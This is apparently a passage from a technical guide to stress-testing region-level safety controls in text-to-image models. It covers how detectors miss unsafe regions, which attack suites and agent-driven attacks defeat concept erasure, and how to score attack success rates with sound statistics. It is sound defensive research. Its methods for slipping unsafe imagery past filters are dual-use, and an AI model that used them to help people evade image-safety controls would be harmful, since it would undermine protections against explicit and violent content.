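| Version of ASCG | UnlearnDiff (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) | MMA-Diffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, every step | 86.6 | 64.6 | 53.1 |
| Mask, every step | 85.2 | 74.7 | 55.5 |
| No mask, selected steps | 84.5 | 67.1 | 52.5 |
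| Mask, selected steps | 88.7 | 83.5 | 59.0 |

The mask improved safety in five of the six comparisons. But it also made the control push harder inside the masked region, so the gain could come from the stronger push rather than its location. Testing the same strong push across the whole image would help separate the two. Even the best version left full nudity in 40.7% of the MMA-Diffusion pictures.

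ASCG's weak suppression outside the mask is a sensible way to limit the damage when the detector misses an unsafe region. In the illustrative case with 60% detection, suppose this suppression stops half of the images with a missed region. The share that gets through then falls from 43% to 1 − (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 23%. The drawback is some change to harmless parts of the picture.

### Late detection and thresholds

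An attack can lower either detection or suppression, and there are several places where a tester should expect this to happen.

A region-level control can fail if it acts at the wrong point in denoising. SafeCtrl's detector, for example, becomes accurate only late in the process. *SafeGuide*, which presents a different control from SafeGuider, reports that unsafe content emerges at different stages for different prompts, so a fixed schedule will suit some prompts better than others. Concept Replacer could have trouble with visual synonyms because its detector runs at only two or three fairly early steps, when these prompts may still look harmless. But Yang and colleagues found that unsafe content appears early in FLUX, so a control that waits may act too late. The attack suite needs prompts that cover both early and late formation of unsafe content.

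Thresholds create a second weak point, because content just below the cut-off may get no correction, as in NLCE's last stage. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between erasing celebrities and preserving other people by changing τ1, the setting that raises GLoCE's gate threshold. At 0.5, the classifier recognised the person meant to be preserved in only 80.17% of pictures. At 5.0, this rose to 97.83%, but the share of erased celebrities who were still recognisable rose to 6.50%. They chose 2.5, which gave 95.17% and 1.17%.

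Some thresholds apply to areas instead of single patches. Yang and colleagues' control for FLUX drops isolated spots from its mask, so it could also discard several small unsafe areas that are far apart. *SP-Guard* selects a top percentage of positions, which avoids a fixed cut-off but can't match the size of every unsafe area. Tests should therefore vary the size, number and visibility of the unsafe areas.

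### Concepts the detector never learned

A region detector learns each concept from a limited set of examples, often ten images or fewer, so an attacker can ask for something related that the examples don't cover.

Concept erasure already has this problem. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that narrower types of an erased concept, and combinations that include it, easily get around the erasure. If a developer erased "dog", for example, a request for a particular breed or a dog with an added attribute might still work.

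The same experiments point to another problem for detectors that use attention maps. The model's attention stayed on the right part of the picture when erasure succeeded but scattered across irrelevant areas when it failed. This is a correlation across erasure methods, and the experiments did not include region detectors, but it suggests that the map may be least accurate when the concept has survived. That would matter for NLCE, which first weakens the concept in the model and then uses attention to find what remains.

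EBSG is meant to improve coverage by dividing each broad harm into families. Violence, for instance, can include blood, brutal actions and weapons, each with its own examples and safe replacement. Operators can add a family without retraining the model, but they have to think of it first, so a tester should test some subtypes that the developers never saw.

### Look-alikes, scenes and styles

A control that works from appearance can wrongly alter harmless things that look like prohibited ones, which is the opposite problem from visual synonyms. Huang and colleagues tested AEGIS on harmless prompts such as chopping tomatoes, which combines a knife with a lot of red, and mannequins, which resemble nude people. AEGIS kept the highest CLIP scores of the controls they compared. Other controls often distorted these pictures, particularly after training on visual synonyms.

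A tester should include harmless look-alikes alongside the attacks. Otherwise a developer could lower the attack success rate by making the detector more likely to flag anything red or skin-coloured, and the results would not show the increase in false positives.

Some harms have no clear region. In a picture of a drug deal, the people, their hands and a small package may each look safe when viewed separately, because the harm comes from the whole scene. A detector trained to find a body part or a weapon has no natural target there, and editing one patch may leave the meaning unchanged. An artist's style is easier to handle in one respect, because GLoCE's gate can open across almost the whole picture, but the control then acts globally and loses most of the benefit of locality.

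*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes a related problem for guidance methods. When harmful and harmless content become entangled as the image forms, a correction may be too weak to remove all the harm, or so broad that it damages the harmless content. Its method estimates this overlap at each step and chooses between strong suppression, a more careful correction and no extra correction. A mask selects regions of the image, so it can't by itself separate harmful and harmless meanings that share the same patches.

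### Conflicts between types of harm

Developers often test a control on nudity alone and then deploy it against many types of harm at once. *When Safety Collides* shows how much this can matter. The researchers ran 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts through Stable Diffusion v1.5 with Safe Latent Diffusion, changing only the list of harms the control guarded against.

| Harms on the list | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts (%) | Harmful pictures, violent prompts (%) |
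|---|---|---|
| No control | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content only | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence only | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Guarding against every type of harm at once made the control much worse at stopping sexual content, because each harm has its own safety direction and these partly cancel when the control combines them. Suppose the safety direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the one for violence is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), which leaves only a fifth of the original correction against sexual content.

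The same weakening occurred with SAFREE, which edits prompt vectors, and with Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 3. The proposed remedy corrects only for the category that best matches the prompt's influence at each step. On a larger set of unsafe prompts, it cut the share of harmful pictures under Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.2% to 9.8%.

These tests did not include a control with a separate region detector, so the size of the effect on such controls is unknown. Some region-level designs avoid adding the directions together. Kil and colleagues assign each position in EBSG's map to the family with the strongest match, and GLoCE uses only the module with the highest gate value in each patch. This prevents the corrections from cancelling each other out, but a patch that contains two harms gets a correction for only one of them. If the control picks the wrong family, it may also apply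 the wrong replacement. A tester should run the control with every category switched on, as users will encounter it, and include images in which harms overlap.

### Open weights

These protections matter little if the user can remove the control. SafeCtrl is a plug-in beside a frozen base model, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Lee and colleagues criticise filters and guidance methods because users can disable them, but GLoCE has much the same weakness. It adds modules after the model's layers, and because the gate depends on each patch's vector, a developer can't simply fold those modules into the existing weights.

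Claims that a region-level control resists attack apply mainly to hosted services, where the operator decides what runs. If users can download the model and remove the control, the relevant attack success rate is that of the base model.

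## Building an attack suite for a region-level control

"Resistant to adversarial prompts" is too vague to test, because every control stops some prompts but not all. A tester has to begin with a claim that the results could disprove.

### Writing the claim in one sentence

For a service that keeps its model private, the claim might be:

> With the control switched on for every category of harm, a customer who sees only the pictures and has 100 tries per target can get a sexual or graphically violent image from FLUX.1 for fewer than 5% of targets.

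A target is one unsafe picture that the attacker wants, described in ordinary words. The numbers in the sentence are only examples, but the sentence specifies which harms count, which base model is under test, what access the attacker has and how many tries they get. If it left any of these open, the developer could choose the easiest case afterwards.

The number of pictures made from each prompt affects the measured success rate but is easy to overlook. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang et al.), a benchmark of risky prompts, makes two pictures from each prompt and counts a success if either is unsafe. If each picture had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, 19% of prompts would count as successes. Someone who made one picture per prompt would report 10% for the same control.

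Testing a claim about what customers can do requires black-box attacks. White-box attacks are still worth running, because the operator already has the weights and a directed search may quickly find something that customers would take months to find.

The developers should then freeze the control, including its thresholds, and the tester should hold some targets back. Once developers change a threshold in response to an attack, results on that attack's targets no longer show how the control performs on new targets.

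### Legal limits and harmless stand-ins

Some content has to stay out of the suite. United States federal law bans computer-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. Testers shouldn't assume that a safety purpose is a defence. The rules on sexual images of real adults vary between countries, so testers need legal advice before they generate anything.

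Automated searches try wording that no person has read, so a search for nudity could drift toward young-looking people without anyone intending it. The tester should limit targets to clearly adult, fictional people, screen each candidate prompt for references to age before it reaches the generator, and stop the run if anything gets past these safeguards.

Testers can use a harmless concept in place of content that nobody may generate, and this is also useful in early work on any control. The developers rebuild the control with the same method and the same number of examples, but for a concept such as "cat", and the testers try to get cats past it. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) uses "cat", with a dog as the safe replacement, and tests both prompts that follow the training templates and reworded ones. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ten objects, including churches, parachutes and gas pumps. Testers can look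 through thousands of such pictures without distress and can publish the ones that got past the control.

One stand-in isn't enough, though. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several erasure methods on four objects. One of them, TRCE, had a 0% ASR for French horns, garbage trucks and tench (a kind of fish), but 71.5% for churches. A result on cats is therefore weak evidence of the ASR for nudity. It is better evidence of how the control fails, for example whether prompts tend to get past the detector or whether the suppression is too weak.

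For a region-level control, the stand-ins should include something small, something that can fill the frame, something that often appears several times in one picture, and something with a close look-alike that the control should leave alone.

### Choosing the attacks

A suite needs several kinds of attack, roughly in this order of effort:

1. Ordinary risky prompts ask for unsafe content without trying to hide it. A control that fails on these has a problem that no attack is needed to reveal.
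2. Fixed prompt sets are cheap to run and allow comparison with published results.
3. Black-box search changes the wording in response to the pictures that come back, as a persistent customer would.
4. White-box optimisation gives some idea of the worst case.
5. A language-model agent plans its own attacks and revises them, so it may try things that the tester didn't think of.

T2I-RiskyPrompt is a good source of ordinary risky prompts. It collected 12,251 prompts from existing datasets, descriptions of web images and GPT-4o, then used GPT-4o to rewrite them all more clearly. It removed near-duplicates, checked the categories by hand and dropped prompts that failed to produce the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. The remaining 6,432 prompts fall into 14 subcategories, which cover illegal activities, copyright and political content as well as nudity and violence.

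Across eight unprotected models, the share of prompts that produced at least one risky picture ranged from 77.4% for PixArt to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are poor evidence for this, because prompts were kept only if they worked on both. But HiDream, which was not used to select prompts, reached 90.3%, compared with 79.0% for Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the selection probably doesn't fully explain the trend.

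They also tested nine defences on Stable Diffusion v1.4, none of which had a separate region detector. The results show why a suite should cover every harm named in the claim. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced a risky picture.

| Control | Sexual (%) | Violent (%) | Disturbing (%) | Illegal activities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 |
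| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 |

TRCE would have come out far ahead in a test of sexual content alone, but 40.1% of the prompts about illegal activities still worked against it. MACE performed more evenly across categories, but its CLIP score fell from 31.0 to 25.1, while TRCE's fell only to 30.5.

The same benchmark has five attacks, but the main experiments run them only against filters on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and not against the nine defences. Before any attack, a keyword filter let through 11.9% of the risky prompts and a text classifier 17.0%. Two image classifiers let through 66.2% and 51.0%, and all four filters together let through 8.9%. (The researchers wrote the keyword list for this benchmark, so 11.9% is probably flattering.)

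Each text filter had a different weakness. MMA-Diffusion, which replaces risky words with invented strings, did well against the keyword filter but was the least successful of the five against the text classifier. Attacks that had a language model write fluent, indirect descriptions did well against the text classifier. A suite with only one of these kinds of attack would have made one of the filters look much stronger than it is. Region-level controls that also check the prompt, such as NLCE and Disciplined Diffusion, need to be tested with both kinds.

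Most published tests draw on the six suites below. The access column separates attacks that use the diffusion model's internals from attacks that don't, following Kim and Qi.

| Suite | Access needed to make the prompts | Aim | Does it make new prompts for each control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | None | Shows how a model handles risky requests from ordinary users | No |
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder, but not the diffusion model | Finds prompts that imply an erased concept | No, it is independent of the target model |
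| MMA-Diffusion | A public text encoder for its prompts | Gets an unsafe meaning past prompt filters, and has a second part that targets image checkers | Not normally |
| SneakyPrompt | Black-box | Finds wording that passes a safety filter and still gives the unsafe picture | Yes, unless testers reuse old prompts |
| P4D | White-box | Finds prompts that make a protected model draw what the base model would | Yes, unless testers reuse old prompts |
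| UnlearnDiffAtk | White-box | Finds prompts that bring back an erased concept | Yes, unless testers reuse old prompts |

Using only one of these attacks is risky because a control's results can vary widely between them. *FlowErase-RL* reports that EraseAnything, a control tested on a FLUX model, had an attack success rate, measured relative to the base model, of 20.5% with P4D and 24.7% with MMA-Diffusion, but 87.1% with UnlearnDiffAtk.

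### Fixed prompts test only transfer

A fixed prompt set shows whether attacks on one system also work on another. This matters because people share prompts that work, but testers still need to search for attacks designed for the new control.

When testers reuse prompts from an earlier white-box attack, they test only whether those prompts transfer to the new target. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) tested its control with released prompts: 285 from Ring-A-Bell, 272 from P4D and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion. P4D needs white-box access to its target, but those 272 prompts were developed against an earlier model. The result shows how ForceForget handles known P4D prompts, and a new P4D search against ForceForget could produce quite different results.

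Fixed prompt sets may especially overstate how well region-level controls work, because a prompt that gets past a text filter can still produce an openly explicit picture, which an image-based detector can easily catch. For example, Shi and colleagues tested NLCE with Ring-A-Bell, which isn't designed to make NLCE's attention maps miss the region.

Researchers who defend image classifiers faced these problems earlier. Attackers make small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. Almost no one tested new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had used.

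Two of the faults they found are easy to repeat with image generators. Some developers tested their defence with an adaptive attack designed for an older one and didn't change it, which makes it close to a fixed attack. Others had their attack optimise a quantity that could go up without bringing the attack closer to success.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the classifier defenses they studied, but that result doesn't predict how often attacks on image generators will succeed. Someone attacking a classifier can adjust every pixel by tiny amounts, which makes gradients very useful, while a user of an image generator can only choose words. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but they wrote before language-model agents could do part of the work.

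The gap between fixed and adaptive results still appears in current work on language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studies instructions that attackers hide in material a model reads, and reports that some defences with a low ASR on fixed attacks reached an ASR of up to 50% under adaptive ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed test used 420 and the adaptive test only 40, all from a subset known to be vulnerable. Adaptive attacks take more resources to run, so a smaller sample is reasonable, but the tester should also report the fixed result on the same sample.

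### Evading the detector and surviving suppression

An adaptive attack on a region-level control must be free either to evade the detector or to produce unsafe content that survives suppression. For each attempt, the tester should record whether the mask covered the unsafe area and whether the final image was unsafe.

| Detector | Final picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the region | Unsafe | Detection failed |
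| Found the region | Unsafe | Suppression failed |
| Found the region | Safe | The control worked |
| No region found | Safe | The prompt may have lost its unsafe meaning, or another part of the control stopped it |

The last row also needs to be checked against the base model. If the base model generates a harmless image from the same prompt and seed, the attack evaded the detector only because it no longer produces harmful content, and the safe result should not be credited to the control.

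*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that detection accuracy can fall much more than attack success rises. The control adds learned safety vectors to the prompt, and a gate sets their strength according to how harmful the prompt seems. When the researchers attacked the gate directly with small changes to the prompt's vector, the gate's accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99.1% to 69.6%, but the share of unsafe pictures rose only from 6.3% to 11.0%.

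The gate's average score on those prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.59, so on average the safety vectors still had more than half their full strength. Reporting only the gate's results would therefore overstate the harm the attack did. But the attack was designed only to fool the gate, not to produce unsafe pictures, so a better attack might reach well above 11.0%. The attack also changed the vector directly, which a customer can't do. PromptSafe gates the whole prompt rather than regions, but the same thing could happen with a soft mask like SafeCtrl's.

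The best way to avoid this problem is to judge every attempt by the final image from the complete system. The detector's output can help the tester understand a failure or guide a search, but a low detector score shouldn't count as a success. The white-box attack on AEGIS fell short on this point because it didn't directly reward unsafe images.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence where possible, and also looking for the one or two parts it depends on. In a region-level control, those are usually the trigger, the detector and the suppression. The tester can probe each separately with the late-forming, small, multiple and borderline regions likely to cause trouble, then use the results to attack the whole system.

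A white-box attack can also fail because the gradients it follows are useless, even if the control is weak. One of the thirteen classifier defences relied on this effect, and GLoCE's gate might produce it by accident. At the gate's steep setting, a patch that scores only 0.01 from the threshold has a gate within one part in a trillion of fully open or fully closed. The gradient there is practically zero, so it gives the search no direction. If a gradient attack fails, the tester should try a black-box search on the same targets before concluding that the control is strong.

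### Using language-model agents as testers

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STACE, a system that designs its own tests. One agent proposes a way to bring back an erased concept, using summaries of research papers, and a second agent criticises the proposal. A third writes and runs the code. The system then checks the pictures and summarises the round for the next one.

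In the main experiment, STACE ran ten rounds with ten variants each, which gave 100 pictures per concept. The ten concepts were three objects, three artists' styles, two cartoon or comic-book characters, nudity and violence. The researchers had removed each concept from a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the erasure method ESD. They also allowed five other approaches 100 pictures per concept.

| Method | Average over ten concepts (%) | Nudity (%) | Violence (%) | Superman (%) |
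|---|---|---|---|---|
| STACE | 51.1 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 48.9 | 84 | 54 | 2 |
| JailFuzzer, another agent system | 42.3 | 52 | 69 | 3 |
| Probes designed by experts | 40.8 | 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Related phrases from a language model | 37.5 | 38 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5 asked directly for prompts | 12.6 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The figures are the percentage of pictures in which the erased concept appeared. The paper prints an average of 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell, but Ring-A-Bell's ten results average 48.9%, so STACE's lead is about two points, not the five that the printed average implies. STACE did best on concepts that were hard to recover, such as Superman. On nudity and violence, which matter most for a safety control, Ring-A-Bell found many more failures than STACE. An agent is therefore better used alongside the older attacks than in place of them.

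GPT-5's result of 12.6% suggests that asking a strong model for prompts once isn't enough. STACE's feedback and its library of papers probably account for much of the difference, but STACE also had more freedom because its agents write code and can use inputs other than text. An ordinary customer couldn't run some of its tests, so to test a claim about customers, the tester would have to limit the agents to prompts and pictures.

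Xue and colleagues also ran STACE on five other erasure methods and on ESD at three strengths. It found at least one failure in 77 of the 80 combinations of concept and model. STACE's ideas produced failures least often on MACE, at 34%, compared with 68% on ESD at its default strength. But only 73% of the ideas for MACE ran successfully, and a crash counted as an attack that found nothing. Among the ideas that ran on MACE, about 47% produced a failure. Testers should report crashes separately, or a control that is hard to run will look safer than it is.

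Each successful idea cost an estimated $0.19, so a developer could afford to repeat the test for every new version of a control. But none of the models in the study had a region detector. A fair adaptive test would give the agents a description of the control, and preferably its code and the mask from each try.

### Comparison runs that isolate locality

Even a thorough attack suite gives only one number for the whole control. To find out whether acting on regions helps or hurts, the tester has to vary the mask and keep everything else fixed. The table lists five runs, with invented results to show how to read them.

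| Run | What the tester does | Invented ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Runs the base model | 80 |
| Control with its own mask | Runs the control as users would meet it | 20 |
| Same suppression everywhere | Sets the mask to full strength at every patch | 8 |
| Hand-drawn mask | Replaces the detector's mask with one drawn around the unsafe area | 10 |
| Random mask | Moves a mask of the same size and shape to a random place | 65 |

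The drop from 80% to 20% is the total effect of the control. The first run also shows whether the prompts work at all. If the base model had an ASR of only 25%, a result of 20% with the control would be unimpressive.

The hand-drawn mask stands in for a perfect detector. In this example it lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 10%, so about half of the failures come from poor detection. Most of the rest come from weak suppression, which a better detector wouldn't fix.

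Suppressing the whole image lowers the hand-drawn mask's 10% only to 8%. Changing the rest of the picture therefore adds little, which favors region-level control. The gap between the real mask's 20% and that 8% is the safety lost by suppressing only a region, and the tester has to weigh it against the damage that whole-image suppression does to harmless pictures. If the masked version did better than whole-image suppression, the tester should check that both used the same strength at each patch, which wasn't the case for ASCG.

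The random mask tests whether location matters. At 65% it does far worse than the real mask, so most of the benefit comes from acting in the right area. If it had reached 25%, the control would be working mostly by disturbing the picture. This test is weak when the unsafe area is large, because a random mask that covers 40% of the picture covers, on average, about 40% of the unsafe area. It works best with small regions and several random placements for each picture.

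A person can draw the mask on the image the base model generates from the same prompt and seed, but the composition may shift once suppression begins, so someone has to check that the mask still fits. A segmentation tool can handle larger numbers of images, provided it isn't the control's own detector. The hand-drawn mask should also start at the same denoising step as the control's own mask. Otherwise it would benefit from acting earlier as well as from being accurate.

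Some designs need a different version of these runs. For GLoCE, the tester can force the gate open or closed at each patch. For Disciplined Diffusion, suppression everywhere would blur the whole picture, leaving it safe but useless, so the hand-drawn and random masks are more informative.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of masks. Prompts found by searching for ways to evade the detector are an easy test for whole-image suppression, which has no detector to evade. The tester should first use the same prompts in all five runs to help locate the failures. They should then repeat the search separately against the masked and whole-image versions, with the same number of tries for each, to see which is harder to bypass. Repeating the search against hand-drawn masks is rarely practical because someone would have to draw a new mask for every try.

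Researchers have come close to this with ActErase, which uses a mask to choose which of the model's internal activations to replace. Sun and colleagues report an ASR of 1.9% for nudity and an FID of 16.65 with the mask. Without it, the ASR was zero, but FID rose to 84.57, a severe loss of quality. They seem to have used I2P's ordinary prompts for this comparison. Their tests with adversarial prompts don't include the version without a mask, so the mask's effect under attack is unknown.

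Finally, every run has to give the control the same information it would have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows why in a study of guardrails that refuse harmful requests. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot. A stronger attack would not have exposed the problem. In an image test, the equivalent mistake would be to give the control a plain description of the target when a real user would have sent only the disguised prompt. GuardPaint's auditor and NLCE's matching step both read the prompt, so this mistake could make either look much harder to bypass than it is.

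## Scoring the images and reporting the results

After running an attack suite, the tester scores thousands of images to calculate an attack success rate (ASR). The ASR depends on the control, but also on what counts as a success, how many images are generated from each prompt and how accurate the judge is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the studies measured different things or measured them badly. Their main example is jailbreaking, but tests of image generators have the same problem.

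### Four ways to count one result

In a hypothetical example, a tester makes four images from each of five prompts with the base model, then does the same with the safety control turned on. The judge can detect several exposed body parts in one image.

| Prompt | Base model: unsafe images | Base model: body parts | Control: unsafe images | Control: body parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
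| B | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 of 20 | 40 | 3 of 20 | 4 |

A paper could report the control's result in any of these ways:

- 4 detected body parts
- an ASR of 15% per image, because 3 of the 20 images are unsafe
- a removal rate of 90%, because detections fell from 40 to 4
- an ASR of 60% per prompt, because 3 of the 5 prompts gave at least one unsafe image

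All four are correct, but the third makes the control look strong and the fourth makes it look weak. The removal rate is especially risky for a region-level control, which may cover one unsafe area and miss another. If every image had four exposed body parts and the control covered three of them, the removal rate would be 75%, but every image would still be unsafe.

Counts of body parts also depend on which parts are on the list. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) counts only exposed buttocks, female breasts, genitalia and anus. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds male breasts, feet, armpits and belly. *ScaleErasure* (2026) gives separate counts for each part on I2P, so it's possible to apply both lists to the same images:

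| Model | Detections, longer list | Detections, shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,042 | 303 |
| UCE | 646 | 345 |
| RECE | 549 | 278 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 46 |

UCE cut total detections on the longer list by 38%, but explicit detections rose by 14%. Nearly all of its apparent gain came from armpit detections, which fell from 485 to 104.

Results for the same control can also look very different across tests. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues report a removal rate of 99.7% on NSFW-56k, a set of 56,000 sexually explicit prompts. In another test on the same set, Stable Diffusion's safety checker still flagged 17% of prompts as harmful after the control had acted. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the tests use different judges and units, but a reader who saw only the first would expect far fewer failures.

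If a report claims how many targets a customer can reach, the tester should score by target and count a target as reached when at least one of the allowed tries produces an unsafe image. The tester should also give the attack success rate (ASR) per image and the raw counts, so that others can convert the result to other units.

### Why one image per prompt is too few

Many studies generate one image per prompt. Shi and colleagues did this on I2P, using the seed that comes with each prompt. The same prompt and control can give a different result with a different seed.

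In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 200 nudity prompts through models with erased concepts, first with the benchmark's own seed and then with 20 random seeds per prompt, which gave 4,000 images per model. For ESD, the failure rate was 14.0% with the single seed and 12.75% with 20, so the single-seed result was close to the 20-seed average.

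The single seed was a much worse guide to individual prompts. When only the prompts that had passed with that seed were run with other seeds, 7% of ESD's images contained nudity. Across the nine existing methods tested, this figure ranged from 1% to 55%.

The prompts that failed the first time were still much more likely than the rest to fail with new seeds. ESD had 28 such prompts, and the published totals imply that about half of the new images from them contained nudity. Extra seeds therefore help a tester separate prompts that fail often from those that fail occasionally.

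The proposed remedy changes the training that erases the concept. A classifier scores images from 20 random starting points, and the model learns from the four that show the most nudity. This reduced the ASR under Ring-A-Bell from 45.68% to 35.55% for ESD and from 53.13% to 32.38% for EAP, another method that retrains the network. The reductions came from the new training, so testing with more seeds shouldn't lower the ASR. With one seed per prompt, successful attacks on ESD fell only from 92 to 80 out of 200, which could be due to chance.

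Twenty seeds per prompt is reasonable if the budget allows. By the earlier retry calculation, 20 independent images have a 64% chance of exposing a prompt that gets past the safety control 5% of the time, while one image has a 5% chance. If an attack used a particular seed to search for its prompt, the tester should report results for that seed separately from results for new seeds, because the prompt may work only with the original seed.

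### Confidence intervals

Suppose attacks succeed on 6 of 200 targets. An ASR of 3.0% seems to support a claim of fewer than 5%, but another 200 targets of the same kind might give a higher figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed ASR, n is the number of targets and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 successes in 200, the interval is 1.4% to 6.4%, so we can't conclude from this test that the true rate is below 5%. For the invented result of 3 unsafe images in 20, the interval is 5% to 36%, even if we treat the images as independent.

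With no successes at all, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

upper bound = 3/n

By the rule of three, 0 successes in 100 attempts gives a 95% upper bound near 3%. The Wilson interval goes up to 3.7%, mainly because it allows 2.5% for error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. With the same one-sided bound, a tester needs at least 59 targets with no successes to support a claim that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, or at least 93 if one attack succeeds.

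Both formulas assume independent attempts, and images from the same prompt are not independent. A rough correction is

effective number of images = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where N is the total, m is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the results of two images from the same prompt. If ρ were 0.3, 4,000 images from 200 prompts would carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. More seeds give a better picture of each prompt, but more prompts usually do more to narrow the interval around the average.

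Komaei Koma and colleagues report an ASR of 0.00% for ACE, another erasure method, after their new training. None of its 4,000 Ring-A-Bell images counted as a success. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the ASR at 0.075% if all the images are independent, but at a safer 1.5% if the 200 prompts are the independent units.

When each prompt has several images, the tester can calculate a confidence interval for the ASR by resampling the prompts a few thousand times with replacement, keeping each prompt's images together, and recalculating the ASR each time. To compare two controls, the tester should use the same prompts and seeds for both and calculate the interval for the difference in ASR.

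### How much judges disagree

A narrow confidence interval doesn't make a result accurate if the images are mislabeled. Komaei Koma and colleagues used two classifiers, NudeNet and Open-NSFW2, to score 4,000 images per model, and five human annotators labeled 2,000. The last two rows of the table show EAP and RECELER, a similar method, after the new training.

| Model | NudeNet (% with nudity) | Open-NSFW2 (%) | People (%) |
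|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 67.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| UCE | 17.2 | 33.5 | 49.7 |
| ESD | 5.3 | 12.8 | 24.0 |
| EAP, new training | 6.9 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| RECELER, new training | 2.6 | 8.2 | 21.8 |

Human annotators found nudity in ESD's images more than four times as often as NudeNet did. The choice of judge can also change which method looks better. After the new training, RECELER scored well ahead of EAP with both classifiers but slightly behind it with the annotators.

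NudeNet can also produce false positives. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it often classified censored or non-explicit images as nudity. This could make a region-level control look worse than it is, because an area the control has covered may still count as a failure.

Part of the disagreement comes from settings such as the confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.6 is common with NudeNet, but *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses 0.45 for any exposed body part, and Kil and colleagues use 0.8 to reduce false alarms. A tester should choose the threshold before the run, save the confidence scores, and also report the results at a lower and a higher threshold, which requires no new images.

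Changing the threshold won't fix a detector that confuses one thing with another. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a manual review of a nudity detector on images chosen because the nudity was easy to see. Its accuracy was 68% to 73%, and it missed 11.94% of cases on generated images.

Some researchers have replaced NudeNet with vision-language models, which can take more of the scene into account. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) does so because of NudeNet's weaknesses on synthetic images. Xiang and colleagues built their judge on LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for assessing image safety. Such judges still need to be checked by hand. If a check showed that a judge detected 16 of 20 explicit images and raised no false alarms, a measured ASR of 15% would mean a true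 ASR of about 19%. With only 20 explicit images, however, the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

False alarms matter most when the true ASR is low. If h is the share of unsafe images that the judge flags and f is the share of safe images that it flags, then

measured ASR = true ASR · h + (1 − true ASR) · f

A judge that labels 92% of both kinds correctly would turn a true ASR of 2% into a measured 9.7%, mostly false alarms. If a hand check gives good estimates of h and f, the tester can work backwards:

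true ASR = (measured ASR − f) / (h − f)

### Harms and images that the judge can't handle

A judge built for one harm may miss another almost completely. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues added an image filter called NSFW-I to Stable Diffusion v1.4. The share of explicit sexual prompts that produced a risky image fell from 97.6% to 17.2%. For weapons and conflict it fell only from 84.6% to 81.6%, and for logos it didn't change. If a tester used NSFW-I to judge weapons images, almost any control would look excellent because the filter would miss most of the risky ones. Q16 had almost the opposite pattern, doing well on blood and badly on explicit sexual images.

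Each harm in the claim therefore needs a suitable judge. For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave a small vision-language model a description of the risky elements that each prompt was supposed to produce, and asked whether the image contained them. This method was 91.8% accurate on average. However, an image could lack the described elements and still be unsafe in another way, so a general judge should check the images too.

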